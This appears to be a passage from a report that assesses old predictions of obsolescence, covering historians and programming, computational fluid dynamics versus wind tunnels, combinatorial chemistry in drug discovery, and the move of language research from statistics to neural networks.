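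This is a reasonable reading of the word, but it makes the prediction much easier to fulfill. Le Roy Ladurie was asking historians to learn a difficult skill, and most of them now use computers without having learned it. Lejeune cites two French historians, Franziska Heimburger and Émilien Ruiz, who observed in 2011 that web tools had become extremely easy to use and required little or no knowledge of computing. They considered this a danger and wanted better training. Rygiel (2017), in *Historien à l'âge numérique*, likewise argues that historians must understand how their digital tools work. This is good advice, because a historian who doesn't know that a search engine misreads old typefaces, for example, may conclude that a word was rare when the scans were merely poor. But the fact that scholars still need to repeat the advice suggests that historians can work without following it.

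*The future of the historian* itself says that historians should learn to use the new tools or at least hire someone who can. If hiring someone is enough, a historian can survive without programming, much as the soil scientists in the earlier example could send their samples to a laboratory. Language models have further weakened the literal claim because they can write a working program from a request in ordinary language. A historian who wants to count names in a thousand parish registers therefore has less reason to learn programming in 2026 than in 1968. Checking the result still takes skill, but much of that skill is knowing the registers.

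In May 1978, ten years after the claim was made, it was wrong on either reading. Quantitative history was flourishing in the United States but had not become the basis of most leading work, and Clavert finds that French historians' use of computers stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. Even *The future of the historian* concedes that, for at least two decades, computers remained vague and incomprehensible to most of the historians Le Roy Ladurie was addressing.

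Read literally, Le Roy Ladurie's claim is still wrong in December 2026, because most historians do not program and they still find jobs and publishers. This report rates the claim as wrong because "programmer" was his own word and his warning was about that skill. If "programmer" means anyone who relies on digital search to find sources, the claim is half right, because the field has adopted such tools but a historian can still publish a book based on paper archives. The claim would count as early only if it meant that historians who refuse to use a computer at all would become obsolete, and there can be very few of them by now.

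## Wind tunnels and computed airflow

In April 1975, Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center predicted that "within a decade computers should begin to supplant wind tunnels" in the design and testing of aircraft. *Reflections on the Effectiveness of Applied Computational Aerodynamics*, a retrospective by a former Lockheed engineer (Raj, 2024), quotes the prediction from their article *Computers vs. Wind Tunnels for Aerodynamic Flow Simulations*. Le Roy Ladurie had threatened historians themselves with obsolescence, but this prediction concerned only a method, because an aerodynamicist who ran a wind tunnel could learn to run a computer.

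Chapman, Mark and Pirtle wrote that computers would have to run about 10,000 times as fast as the Illiac IV, a supercomputer of the time, to become the main source of airflow data for aircraft design. They expected such a machine in the mid-1980s "or somewhat later".

### How a computer calculates airflow

A wind tunnel blows air past a model while instruments measure the forces and pressures on it. Engineers have to correct the results, because the tunnel's walls and the model's mount disturb the air, and because air flows differently around a small object. They measure the effect of scale with the *Reynolds number*, which compares the momentum of the air with its internal friction:

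Re = speed × length × air density / air viscosity

A one-tenth scale model tested in ordinary air at the aircraft's speed has only a tenth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Some tunnels reduce the gap by compressing or chilling the gas, but few can match the Reynolds number of a large airliner in flight.

*Computational fluid dynamics* (CFD) replaces the wind-tunnel model with a calculation. Engineers describe the shape of the aircraft and fill the space around it with a grid of points, packed most closely near the surface, where the air slows from full speed to rest within a thin *boundary layer*. The computer then applies the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. It works with differences between neighboring points, as the equation-based weather models do. After calculating the flow, it adds up the pressure and friction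 over the whole surface to get lift and drag.

Turbulence makes this much harder. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are too fine for any affordable grid. Most engineering programs therefore compute only the average flow. They treat each velocity as an average plus a fluctuation, so that u = U + u′ in one direction and v = V + v′ in another. The average of the two velocities multiplied together is then

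average of uv = UV + average of u′v′

The last term is the momentum that eddies carry from one part of the flow to another. The averaged equations cannot determine it, so engineers estimate it with a *turbulence model*, which often treats the eddies as if they made the air more viscous. *Large-eddy simulation* is more faithful because it computes the large eddies directly and models only the small ones, but it needs a far finer grid.

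Doubling a grid's resolution in three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many points and usually, as in the weather models, twice as many time steps, so the computation grows by a factor of 16. By the same reasoning, a grid n times finer takes n⁴ times as much computation. The machine that the 1975 article called for, 10,000 times as fast as the Illiac IV, could therefore make the grid of such a simulation only ten times finer.

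### The computers arrived and the tunnels stayed

Chapman expanded on the forecast in the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' 1979 Dryden Lecture, predicting that rapid growth in computing power and in what engineers could calculate would transform aircraft design. In *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), Edward Kraft of the US Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Center found that the field had exceeded many of the lecture's computing forecasts, but that aircraft development had not changed as much as Chapman envisioned. The average number of wind tunnel hours per new aircraft rose over the same 30 years.

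Chapman was wrong about one important computing forecast. He expected large-eddy simulation of a complete aircraft during the 1990s. A NASA panel reviewed this and similar estimates in *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, eds., 2012). A later projection, from the 1980s, suggested that a computer performing slightly more than one trillion operations per second could simulate a whole aircraft at moderate Reynolds numbers. By the time of the report, NASA had a computer that could perform about 50 trillion in practice, but nobody was contemplating such a simulation of even a single wing at large Reynolds numbers.

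The forecasters had underestimated how many grid points a simulation would need. Chapman assumed that the number needed for the outer part of the boundary layer would grow as the Reynolds number to the power of 0.4, but later work found that it grows in direct proportion. A tenfold rise in the Reynolds number therefore requires ten times as many points, rather than 2.5 times. For one wing at a Reynolds number of 10 million, Chapman's estimate was 800 million points, while Philippe Spalart and colleagues later estimated 100 billion, even on generous assumptions. Malik and Bushnell thought that an accurate simulation of a complete aircraft might have to wait until after 2050.

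Engineers also could not make full use of the computers they had. Kraft reported that the best CFD programs ran efficiently on only about 5,000 processors, when the largest computers were moving toward 100,000 or more.

### Did computing reduce testing?

Kraft's finding seems to conflict with the panel's. According to Kraft, tunnels became at least four times as efficient, but their users used the gain to collect more data rather than book fewer hours. The F-35 fighter needed about as many tunnel hours as the F-22 had a decade earlier. Malik and Bushnell, however, call CFD "partially responsible" for a reduction in tunnel testing over four decades. They report that the Boeing 777 and 787 needed significantly less testing than earlier designs, partly because of computing, and that NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia had closed 22 tunnels since 1980.

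Most of the conflict disappears once testing hours per aircraft are separated from total testing hours. If an industry went from developing ten aircraft at a time to four, and each needed 50% more testing than before, total testing would fall by 40%. Tunnels would close even though no designer had replaced any testing with a computer. Something like this did happen. Kraft counts 60 military aircraft programs in the 1950s, whereas an engineer starting out in 2010 could expect to work on one or two new designs in a career.

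The drop in testing for the two airliners is harder to reconcile with Kraft's rising average, which covers commercial as well as military aircraft. But an average can rise while the figures for two airliners fall, and Kraft names commercial aircraft design as one of two areas where CFD had a significant impact. A company such as Boeing controls the whole process and can check its CFD programs against its earlier aircraft, whereas military development involves many organizations that don't share their tools. Kraft also contributed to the NASA panel, which makes outright disagreement between them less likely.

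The closures are weak evidence that computers replaced tunnels. Malik and Bushnell list several other causes, including old buildings that cost more to maintain each year and a change in NASA's accounting. Before the 1990s, research programs could use the tunnels essentially for free, and use fell broadly when NASA began to charge. Twelve of the 22 closed tunnels were hypersonic, meaning they tested vehicles at several times the speed of sound. The panel considered this probably the hardest speed range for CFD, so computers are unlikely to have made those tunnels unnecessary.

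The magazine Aerospace America reported in June 2018 that the number of working tunnels in the United States had fallen from 120 in 1985 to 61 in 2009, as CFD became more common. The number of new aircraft was falling in the same years, so these national figures also don't show how much of the decline was due to CFD.

Both main assessments came from people with a stake in the outcome. Kraft's employer operated wind tunnels, and Langley's director, who wanted to cut costs, had commissioned the panel to find out how far simulation could replace physical test facilities. Even so, the panel concluded that designers would still need tunnels and that turbulence research would require more tests.

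### Why cruise was the easy part

Computing replaced a good deal of testing for aircraft in cruise. In steady, level flight, air follows the wing's surface nearly all the way to its rear edge, which engineers call *attached flow*. The turbulence in this flow mostly stays in the boundary layer and behaves much the same from one wing to the next, so a turbulence model adjusted on old wings works reasonably well on a new one. A 2004 RAND industry survey, summarized by Malik and Bushnell, found that computational fluid dynamics (CFD) had cut the testing hours required for such work on transport aircraft by about half.

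At steep angles, in hard maneuvers or with the flaps down, the air can break away from the surface and leave a region of large, irregular eddies. Their form depends on the shape and conditions, so a model that worked for one *separated flow* may fail for another. Malik and Bushnell show this on a single wing during a simulated pull-up at 2.5 times normal gravity. The computed pressures agreed fairly well with tunnel measurements near the fuselage, where the flow was mostly attached, but less well toward the tip, where it had separated.

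Even a small region of separated flow can make a computed result inaccurate. In 2001, at the first of a series of drag prediction workshops, specialists ran their programs on the same airliner shape. Engineers measure drag in *counts*, each 0.0001 of the drag coefficient, and designers want accuracy to one count. Results from different tunnels varied by four counts, while the computed values had a standard deviation of 35 counts, partly because of small regions of separated flow on the wing. Later workshops brought clear improvement, but Kraft used one of them to warn that a typical publication shows how well a single program matched test data, whereas the workshop's combined results from many programs showed that they still had much room for improvement.

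Cruise design accounts for less than 20% of the aerodynamic work on a large transport aircraft. The manufacturer also has to show that the aircraft is safe when it stalls, loses an engine, collects ice or makes an emergency descent, and many of these conditions involve separated flow. Computation could therefore take over cruise design, the best-known part of the job, and leave most of the testing in place.

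Wind tunnels can also produce more data than computation in the same time. Building a detailed metal model can cost $1 million, but once it is in place, a tunnel can produce some data in 30 seconds that would take weeks to compute, as a NASA engineer told Aerospace America. Kraft put the number of data points needed to establish an aircraft's stability and control at about 2.5 million, and cited estimates that computing them all with the tools of 2010 would take 100 to 1,200 years. CFD is therefore most useful early in design, when designers want to compare many shapes at a few conditions. A software engineer told Aerospace America that CFD could reduce 20 or 30 candidate models to the two or three most promising.

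Onboard computers have increased the demand for wind tunnel data. Pilots of older aircraft moved the control surfaces themselves and felt how the aircraft responded, but a computer moves them in a modern fighter or airliner, and the computer's designers have to know in advance how the aircraft will respond at each speed, angle and setting. Manufacturers have also generally stopped building prototypes of large transports and expect a new type to enter service within a year of its first flight, which leaves little time to correct a bad prediction.

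### The tunnel as a check

Malik and Bushnell divide the replacement of tunnels into stages. At first, engineers use CFD only to explore likely problems. Later they use it to supplement tunnel data, and then as the main source of data, with a few tunnel tests near the end of development as an independent check. In the final stage, they stop using tunnels. The panel judged that cruise design for conventional aircraft had reached the stage where tunnels serve as a late check, while the large data sets for the rest of flight still came mainly from tunnels. It expected the industry to stay at the checking stage for a long time.

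Cost is one reason wind tunnels remain in use. Testing of every kind makes up only a few percent of the cost of developing an aircraft, and Kraft estimates that the tunnel campaign is about 5% of the testing cost for a twin-engine fighter. Eliminating it would save a fraction of 1% of the development cost and add a risk that is hard to estimate. A structural flaw discovered only in flight can add up to $1 billion and a year to a program, and military programs find ten such flaws on average even after extensive simulation and testing. Certification also includes final tunnel tests, so regulators would have to change their rules even where the calculations are good enough.

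Improving CFD also depends on wind tunnels. Researchers refine turbulence models by comparing them with detailed measurements of separated flow, most of which come from experiments. If the tunnels closed, researchers would lose the data they need to improve the programs.

Kraft proposed combining the two methods. Engineers would fit a quick-to-compute mathematical approximation to a limited number of simulations, find where it was most uncertain, and run tunnel tests only there. Today, a neural network trained on finished simulations could serve as the approximation, and it would run far faster than the simulation programs. But its training data would still contain those programs' errors in separated flow, so engineers would have to check its predictions there too.

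NASA's Orion capsule shows how hard it is to predict when wind tunnel tests will become unnecessary. Because Orion closely resembles the Apollo capsules, NASA engineers expected to do nearly all of its aerodynamic analysis by computer. Aerospace America reported that differences in size and materials, among other things, led them to use tunnels as much as Apollo's engineers had in the 1960s, although the combined analysis from tunnels and computers was much more refined.

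### A date that kept moving

The ten years that Chapman, Mark and Pirtle had allowed ended in April 1985. Raj reproduces a parody that a student journal ran that summer, in which engineers of the future discover that they can predict their programs' output by blowing air past a small wooden model. In 1989, *The Electronic Wind Tunnel* in Air and Space Forces Magazine described the Air Force's $3 billion complex of tunnels and test chambers at Arnold as the world's largest aerospace ground-test facility.

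Later forecasts moved the date further away. In a 2004 study, RAND estimated that full replacement was decades off. Malik and Bushnell's panel thought that CFD could largely replace tunnels for separated flow after 20 more years of improvement in computer speed, provided that researchers also developed an accurate turbulence model. In 2018 an engineer at a CFD software company told Aerospace America that no computer of the next 20 years would be able to reproduce the turbulence in separated flow. The expected wait had doubled in the 43 years since the original prediction. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was then preparing to replace its 79-year-old tunnel with a new $18 million one.

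Raj's 2024 assessment supports the first half of the claim and contradicts the second. It describes computed aerodynamics as necessary for designing anything that moves through air. But it still lists experiment and computation as the two main ways to get aerodynamic data, and calls the goal of fully effective computation "apparently unattainable".

The usual penalties for obsolescence, losing a job or failing to get published, apply to people, so here a wind tunnel counts as obsolete if designers of new aircraft no longer need it. By that test, the claim was half right at its 1985 deadline, but only narrowly. Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell had each developed programs that computed the flow around complex aircraft shapes, and simpler methods had been in wide use since the 1960s. However, these programs mostly ignored viscosity, and a stricter judge could reasonably say that design did not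 yet depend on them and mark the claim wrong.

As of December 2026, the claim is half right, and there is much less doubt about adoption. This verdict relies on evidence up to 2024 and assumes manufacturers have not given up their tunnels since. The claim can be read more generously if "begin" means only that computers had to take over some of the tunnel's work. They had clearly done so by 2004, when RAND found that cruise testing had fallen by half. On that reading, the claim was either right or premature, depending on how much of the change had happened by 1985.

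## Drug discovery and combinatorial chemistry

In the 1990s, drug companies spent heavily on machines that make and test chemical compounds in bulk, and many large companies closed the programs that had searched soil microbes and other natural sources for medicines. Aerodynamicists, by contrast, kept their wind tunnels running while they found out what computers could do.

The search for a drug usually starts with a *target*, typically a protein involved in a disease. Researchers look for a *lead*, a compound that acts on the target well enough to be worth improving. Medicinal chemists then change the lead slightly, test the new version, and use the result to choose the next change. Drug Discovery Online (1999) estimated that a chemist working this way made 25 to 100 compounds a year. In Stanford eCorner's *History* (2003), Ringold, who had joined the Californian company Affymax, complains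 that the industry's way of making and testing drugs had barely changed in almost a century.

### Making and testing a million compounds

*Combinatorial chemistry* makes large collections of compounds, called libraries, by joining a set of smaller building blocks in every possible combination. If a molecule has three positions and chemists have 100 building blocks for each, they can make

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 compounds

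The "split and mix" method can make a million compounds in 300 reactions. Chemists divide a batch of tiny plastic beads among 100 vessels and attach a different building block in each. They pool and shuffle the beads, divide them again and attach a second block, then repeat the process for a third. Each bead passes through only one vessel per round, so it ends up carrying copies of a single compound. *The impact of genomics on medicinal chemistry* (Metcalf, 1998) describes an early example in which researchers used 19 amino acids to build chains of five, which gave 19⁵ = 2,476,099 different peptides, or short proteins.

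With this method, an active bead carries no label, so chemists have to work out afterwards which compound is on it. They also cannot purify anything until they release the finished compound from the bead. Metcalf calculated that if each step yields a 90% pure product, the product after six steps is at most 53% pure (0.9⁶). Early libraries therefore consisted mainly of molecules that chemists could build in a few steps, whereas a complicated natural antibiotic can take more than 20.

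*High-throughput screening* uses robots to test a library of compounds. A robot puts each compound into its own well on a plate, along with the target, and a detector measures any effect. By 1999 the robots could test up to 100,000 samples a day. A chemist making 100 compounds a year would have needed 1,000 years to supply one day of testing, and Drug Discovery Online called the old approach a "totally unsatisfactory" way to supply the robots.

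### Promises and a warning

A letter in The Scientist traces combinatorial chemistry to the early 1980s, when Mario Geysen, then in Melbourne, found a way to make many peptides at once on a set of pins. The founder of one combinatorial startup recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Winning Combinations* (1998) that medicinal chemists had found the approach "completely inelegant and ugly". They also objected that enzymes in the stomach break peptides down.

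Resistance faded once researchers could make small molecules that more closely resembled ordinary drugs. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into startups. One, Pharmacopeia, offered to raise a chemist's output from about 50 compounds a year to 100,000 and to cut the cost of each from at least $5,000 to a few dollars, according to India Environment Portal's *Taking a short cut*. In 1996, Brown reported in *Drug, Biotech Firms Beginning To Embrace Combinatorial Chemistry* that drug companies were already retraining chemists and hiring new ones who knew the methods.

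Most claims in this field promised benefits rather than warned of obsolescence. The clearest claim that chemists had to adopt the new methods came from Metcalf, of the drug company SmithKline Beecham. Gene sequencing was identifying possible drug targets much faster than chemists could work on them. Estimates of the number of human genes then ran from 80,000 to 100,000, several times the true figure. The company had made about 1,000 compounds over several years for just two receptors, proteins that pass signals into a cell, and it now had more than 50 new receptors of the same family to study. Metcalf argued that chemists could not handle so many one at a time, adding that competitors had similar information and that "opportunities will be wasted if one is restricted to iterative methods".

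Metcalf warned only that companies would miss drugs, not that they would disappear. Metcalf also guessed that only perhaps 10–20% of drug candidates would come straight out of combinatorial libraries. The rest would need improving by traditional methods, so the success of combinatorial chemistry would create more work for traditional chemists.

In the same year, Luke Schneider of the research firm SRI International made a blunter claim about a different industry. He told MIT Technology Review that makers of chemicals and materials would soon be "more or less forced" to adopt combinatorial methods, because rivals could use the methods to find ways around a company's patents.

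### What the companies did

BioCentury's *CombiChem* called the technology mainstream "at least in the sense that every pharmaceutical company wants it". Glaxo bought Affymax for $533 million in 1995 to get the technology. BioWorld reported that the offer was 67% above the previous day's share price, and that Glaxo's head, Richard Sykes, expected the purchase to significantly improve the company's ability to find new medicines.

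Large companies closed their natural-product programs during the 1990s and early 2000s. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* reports that many also broke up or sold their extract collections. Managers thought that the extracts kept yielding known compounds, that the molecules were too complex to make economically, and that turning an extract into a medicine took too long.

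These complaints were reasonable. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, agrees that rediscovery had made the search for natural antibiotics impractical. Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, notes that people also considered crude fermentation broths unsuitable for robotic screening. One remedy was to separate the broths into simpler fractions first, but a company that had just bought a million clean synthetic compounds had little reason to do so.

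### Very few drugs began in a library

David Newman and Gordon Cragg, two natural-product researchers formerly at the US National Cancer Institute, have repeatedly counted the world's newly approved drugs by origin. In an edition published after 2005, they found only one drug that had begun in a combinatorial library, the cancer drug sorafenib. The latest edition, *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* (Newman and Cragg, 2020), covers 1,881 drugs approved between January 1981 and September 2019, including 1,394 small molecules. They found two drugs that had begun in such libraries, sorafenib and ataluren, and called one of the two "a little speculative". They also listed a third, vemurafenib, which came from a variation on the method.

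Three in 1,394 is about 0.2%, but that total includes drugs approved in the 1980s, before companies took up the technology around 1990. Because drugs take many years to develop, a fairer count would start in 2005, when regulators approved sorafenib. Newman and Cragg's yearly figures imply at least 350 small-molecule approvals from then until 2019, which still leaves the share below 1%. Metcalf's 10–20% referred to candidates, many of which fail, rather than approved drugs, but library compounds would have had to fail far more often than others to explain a gap this large.

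Natural products fared much better. *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics* calculates from the same data that 5% of the small molecules were unaltered natural products and 26% were modified versions of them. The two groups made up 71% of antibacterial drugs. Some accounts trace 67% of all small-molecule drugs to natural sources, but that total includes synthetic drugs that imitate a natural substance or use the active part of one. Newman and Cragg want more research on natural products, so a skeptic could fairly exclude these looser categories, but that wouldn't change the number of drugs from combinatorial libraries.

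The high share for natural products also doesn't prove that companies were wrong to close their programs. Many of the modified versions belong to drug families that researchers discovered decades earlier, and nobody knows what the closed programs would have found. The count ends in 2019, although later reviews such as *Molecular Docking of Natural Products* still rely on it.

### Seventy screens and five leads

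The new methods faced their hardest test in antibiotic research. Researchers published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, and Metcalf expected such work to reveal every possible target for fighting infection. Several companies returned to antibacterial research as a result. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) describes the combined effort of SmithKline Beecham and Glaxo Wellcome, which merged in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Over seven years, their scientists evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns.

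Those campaigns produced five leads, a success rate of 7%. In his slides, Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, compared this result with Pfizer's four leads from 62 campaigns and an industry average success rate of 80% across all diseases.

Screening usually found leads, but bacteria were a special problem. Most of GSK's campaigns tested compounds against an isolated enzyme, but an antibiotic also has to get inside a living bacterium, and many species have an extra outer membrane that keeps most compounds out. Patients also have to take antibiotics at very high doses, so slight toxicity that would be acceptable in another drug can rule out an antibiotic. Vallance's slides describe good targets as plentiful and good leads as hard to find. Lewis wrote in 2013 that nearly all the antibiotics in use were discovered in the 1940s to 1960s or derived from those discoveries.

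### Why more compounds did not mean more drugs

Silver lists "We need to test more samples" among the things antibacterial researchers thought were the problem. But the number of samples was not the field's *binding constraint*, the step that limits progress so much that easing any other helps little. Companies had removed one bottleneck and run into the next. Kubinyi (2004), in *Changing Paradigms in Drug Discovery*, recalls that the early libraries often produced no valuable hits, or hits that failed later in development. When the libraries improved, the bottleneck became how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a compound.

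A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little quantity can help. Suppose that compounds' scores in a screen follow a bell curve, and that ρ is the correlation between those scores and performance in patients, much like the ρ that Kahneman and Tversky used to correct forecasts. If performance also follows a bell curve and the two are linearly related, then

expected performance in patients = ρ × score in the screen

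with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 random compounds will score about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. If ρ is 0.4, the thousandfold larger library raises expected performance from 1.3 to 1.9. A company could get the same improvement from the original 1,000 compounds by using a test with a ρ of 0.6. And if the larger library consists of worse molecules, as many early ones did, even the small gain may disappear.

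The industry's overall productivity fits this explanation. Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, writes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Over the same period, screening, DNA sequencing and computing became far cheaper or more common. In 2012 Scannell and colleagues named the trend "Eroom's law", reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the improvement of computer chips. One of their explanations was that the industry overestimates how much basic research and brute-force screening raise the chance that a compound will prove safe and effective in people.

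Combinatorial chemistry cannot have caused a decline in productivity that began 40 years before companies adopted it. Stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs made each new approval more expensive, and productivity might have fallen further without the new tools. The trend is evidence only that the tools did not produce the surge of new medicines their sellers had promised.

### What the field kept

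One person in the industry told McGee, a trade-press editor, that companies had bought "a very seductive dream" of skipping years of chemistry and pharmacology. The same person considered high-throughput screening an essential tool. Companies kept the screening robots but changed the compounds they tested. Otrompke reported in the trade press that groups now typically made 20 to 100 compounds in each round, for a specific purpose, and that the larger libraries had become much purer. Newman and Cragg also describe a move to focused collections of about 100 to 3,000 compounds. They consider combinatorial chemistry unmatched for improving a structure already known to be active. Counts of drugs by origin don't include this contribution.

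Very large libraries have also returned, in a different form. In a *DNA-encoded library*, chemists tag each compound with a strand of DNA and lengthen the strand whenever they add a building block, so the sequence records how they made the compound. They can mix the whole library with a target in one tube, wash away whatever does not stick, and identify the compounds that remain by reading their DNA. This solves the old problem of identifying the compound on an unlabeled bead. Chemists still can't tell from this test whether a compound that sticks to a protein will be safe or will reach the right part of the body.

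Whether the field adopted combinatorial chemistry depends on how the term is defined. Lowe, a medicinal chemist and columnist, wouldn't apply it to making a focused series of similar compounds. By that strict definition, Metcalf's claim was wrong in 2008, because by then most companies had given up on huge libraries as their main source of leads. But Metcalf's example was a library built around part of a known blood-pressure drug, and Metcalf also counted arrays of separately made compounds as combinatorial. By that broader definition, the adoption half of the claim came true within ten years.

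The prediction that those who did not adopt combinatorial chemistry would become obsolete had not come true. Hardly any large company refused the technology outright, so adopters cannot be cleanly compared with non-adopters. Still, a company without large libraries would have missed very few of the drugs that reached patients, and iterative chemists remained in demand, as Metcalf had predicted. The claim was half right in 2008, and that assessment has not changed as of December 2026.

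### The price of moving early

GlaxoSmithKline gave up Affymax in July 2001. Four months earlier, domain-b's *GlaxoSmithKline to sell-off Affymax* (2001) had reported that the company expected to get about $400 million for it. Instead, GlaxoSmithKline (2001) announced that it would transfer the business to a group of venture capital firms in exchange for non-voting shares. The company recorded the sale of about £3 million in net assets and took a charge of about £305 million, nearly all of it for the premium Glaxo had paid for Affymax in 1995.

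That charge overstates the loss. GSK went on using Affymax's methods in its own laboratories. The purchase had also given Glaxo 65% of Affymetrix, a gene-chip maker that had grown out of Affymax, and Glaxo had already made good money from that stake. Gene chips may therefore have been the most profitable part of the purchase, although Glaxo did not buy Affymax for them.

The loss from closing natural-product programs is harder to estimate. A company can buy a newer robot when the technology improves, but it can't easily rebuild a collection of extracts that took decades to gather, or rehire the people who knew how to work with it. Britain's Met Office started computer forecasting ten years after the Americans and suffered little from the delay. A drug company that had waited as long could have bought purer, better-designed libraries around 2000 and still had its extracts to test alongside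 them.

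## Language researchers and neural networks

Researchers in *natural language processing* (NLP), who write programs that translate, sort or answer questions about text, adopted neural networks, and within a few years the networks could do many of the tasks the field had worked on for decades. Drug companies, by contrast, adopted combinatorial chemistry and got very few drugs from it. NLP, also called computational linguistics, had already changed its main method once, when statistics replaced grammar rules around 1990.

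### From grammar to counting

Much of the statistical approach came from IBM, where Frederick Jelinek took over a speech recognition group in 1972. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how the group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given a recording A, the program searches for the string of words W that maximizes

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say them, which makes the program choose "a loaf of bread" over "a loaf of bred".

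A linguist in the group, Stan Petrick, offered to estimate the second factor by writing "a little grammar", but never did. The group counted three-word sequences in a collection of text instead. If "the annual" occurs 200 times and "the annual report" 50 times, the estimated probability of "report" after "the annual" is 50/200, or 25%. A sequence missing from the collection would get a probability of zero, and the program would then always get it wrong. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words:

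P = λ₃ × (three-word estimate) + λ₂ × (two-word estimate) + λ₁ × (one-word estimate)

The three weights add up to one. Nothing in the formula refers to nouns, verbs or grammar.

People often sum up this period with a remark of Jelinek's. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) repeats the version in which "every time I fire a linguist" the speech recognizer gets better. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* describes the wording and date as unclear, and cites a textbook in which Jelinek recalled a milder version: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Jelinek's 2009 speech mentions no firings. Three linguists had joined the speech group on temporary transfer and later returned to their old group. Jelinek's group did not give up on grammar, either. They were dissatisfied with counting and "sure" that a grammatical approach would do better, so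 in 1987 they paid Lancaster University to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences.

The rest of the field changed quickly. According to Church and Liberman, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) quotes a 1992 workshop overview that already called the change a "paradigm shift".

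Shared tests, or benchmarks, spread at about the same time. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers. Some remembered an earlier period when a system succeeded if its demonstration amazed the audience. Benchmarks let researchers compare methods by score. Some interviewees complained that benchmarks also cut off funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which stayed out of favor until about 2011.

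### How networks replaced each layer

Before 2013, a typical language system was a chain of separate programs. One labeled each word's part of speech, another worked out the sentence's structure, and a third used the results for a task such as finding company names. Each program used clues, called *features*, that researchers designed, such as whether a word followed "Mr." or had a capital letter. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) describes hand-built features as time-consuming and often incomplete. Each task needed its own system, and a researcher could spend a career on one task.

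Neural networks first replaced the features. In 2013 a program called word2vec made it cheap to represent each word as a *word vector*, a list of numbers learned from text. In its simplest form, the network tries to predict a word from one neighboring word. It multiplies the neighbor's vector by the vector of each candidate word i to get a score uᵢ, then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i | neighbor) = e^(uᵢ) / (sum of e^(uⱼ) over every word j in the vocabulary)

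Training adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the pairs that actually occur, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers could put these vectors into their existing systems.

However, each word had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. *Recurrent networks* could use context because they process a sentence word by word and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. ELMo, released in 2018, processed each sentence in both directions and gave "bank" a different vector in each sentence.

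Google researchers introduced the *transformer* in 2017. It relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, which makes it practical to train on very large amounts of text. According to an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025), one of its inventors stressed at a workshop that the design used no insights from language, and much of the audience dismissed it as "hacks". In October 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer already trained on general text that needed only a little further training for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often needed only a few lines of instructions. By then one model could do the work that had taken a chain of separate steps.

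### Manning's reasons not to panic

At a 2015 workshop in Lille, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared natural language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of *deep learning* (the use of neural networks with many layers), "waiting to be flattened". In the blog post *Never thought I would say this* (2015), a linguist took this as a prediction of extinction. Manning, who reported the comparison in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, an article based on his 2015 address as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, told colleagues not to panic.

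Part of the reassurance was that deep learning had so far improved language processing less than speech or image recognition. Manning thought this "could easily" remain true. It stopped being true about three years later, when BERT began breaking records on many tasks. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of recent students' dissertations, and told Quanta Magazine that five years of a student's work now looked like a month's. Manning was right, however, not to share the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan's doubt that huge amounts of data and a black-box network were the way to handle language.

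Manning also argued that the field could only benefit when the most influential people in machine learning named language as the problem to work on. The field's growth supports this. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counted 313 papers at EMNLP, one of the main conferences, in 2015 and 1,269 in 2024. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 32,010 papers from 2018 to 2022 (about 6,400 a year) in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, and 42,019 from 2023 to June 2026 (about 12,000 a year).

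The most important reason was that NLP is the study of language, not of any one method. Its problems would remain whichever kind of machine learning worked best, and people who knew about language would design the solutions. Some problems did remain. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave Quanta Magazine the example of a math problem about sharing a key lime pie. A program can translate it into Hindi correctly, but its readers have never heard of the dish.

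But many of the field's problems were intermediate steps that researchers had invented to reach something useful. Manning's own example of good design work was Universal Dependencies, a common scheme for marking grammatical structure in all languages. Linguists can use it to study language, but a network that translates directly from one language to another has no parser and so doesn't need it. Manning had assumed that solving the problems of language would require knowledge of language, and the transformer's success is strong evidence against that.

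### How fast the field switched

*Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) found that neural terms were already the most frequent in ACL papers from 2015. Statistical machine translation, which had displaced grammar rules, was itself in decline within two decades. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) tracked paper titles and found that the term "statistical machine translation" spread in the early 2000s and then declined as "neural machine translation" rose.

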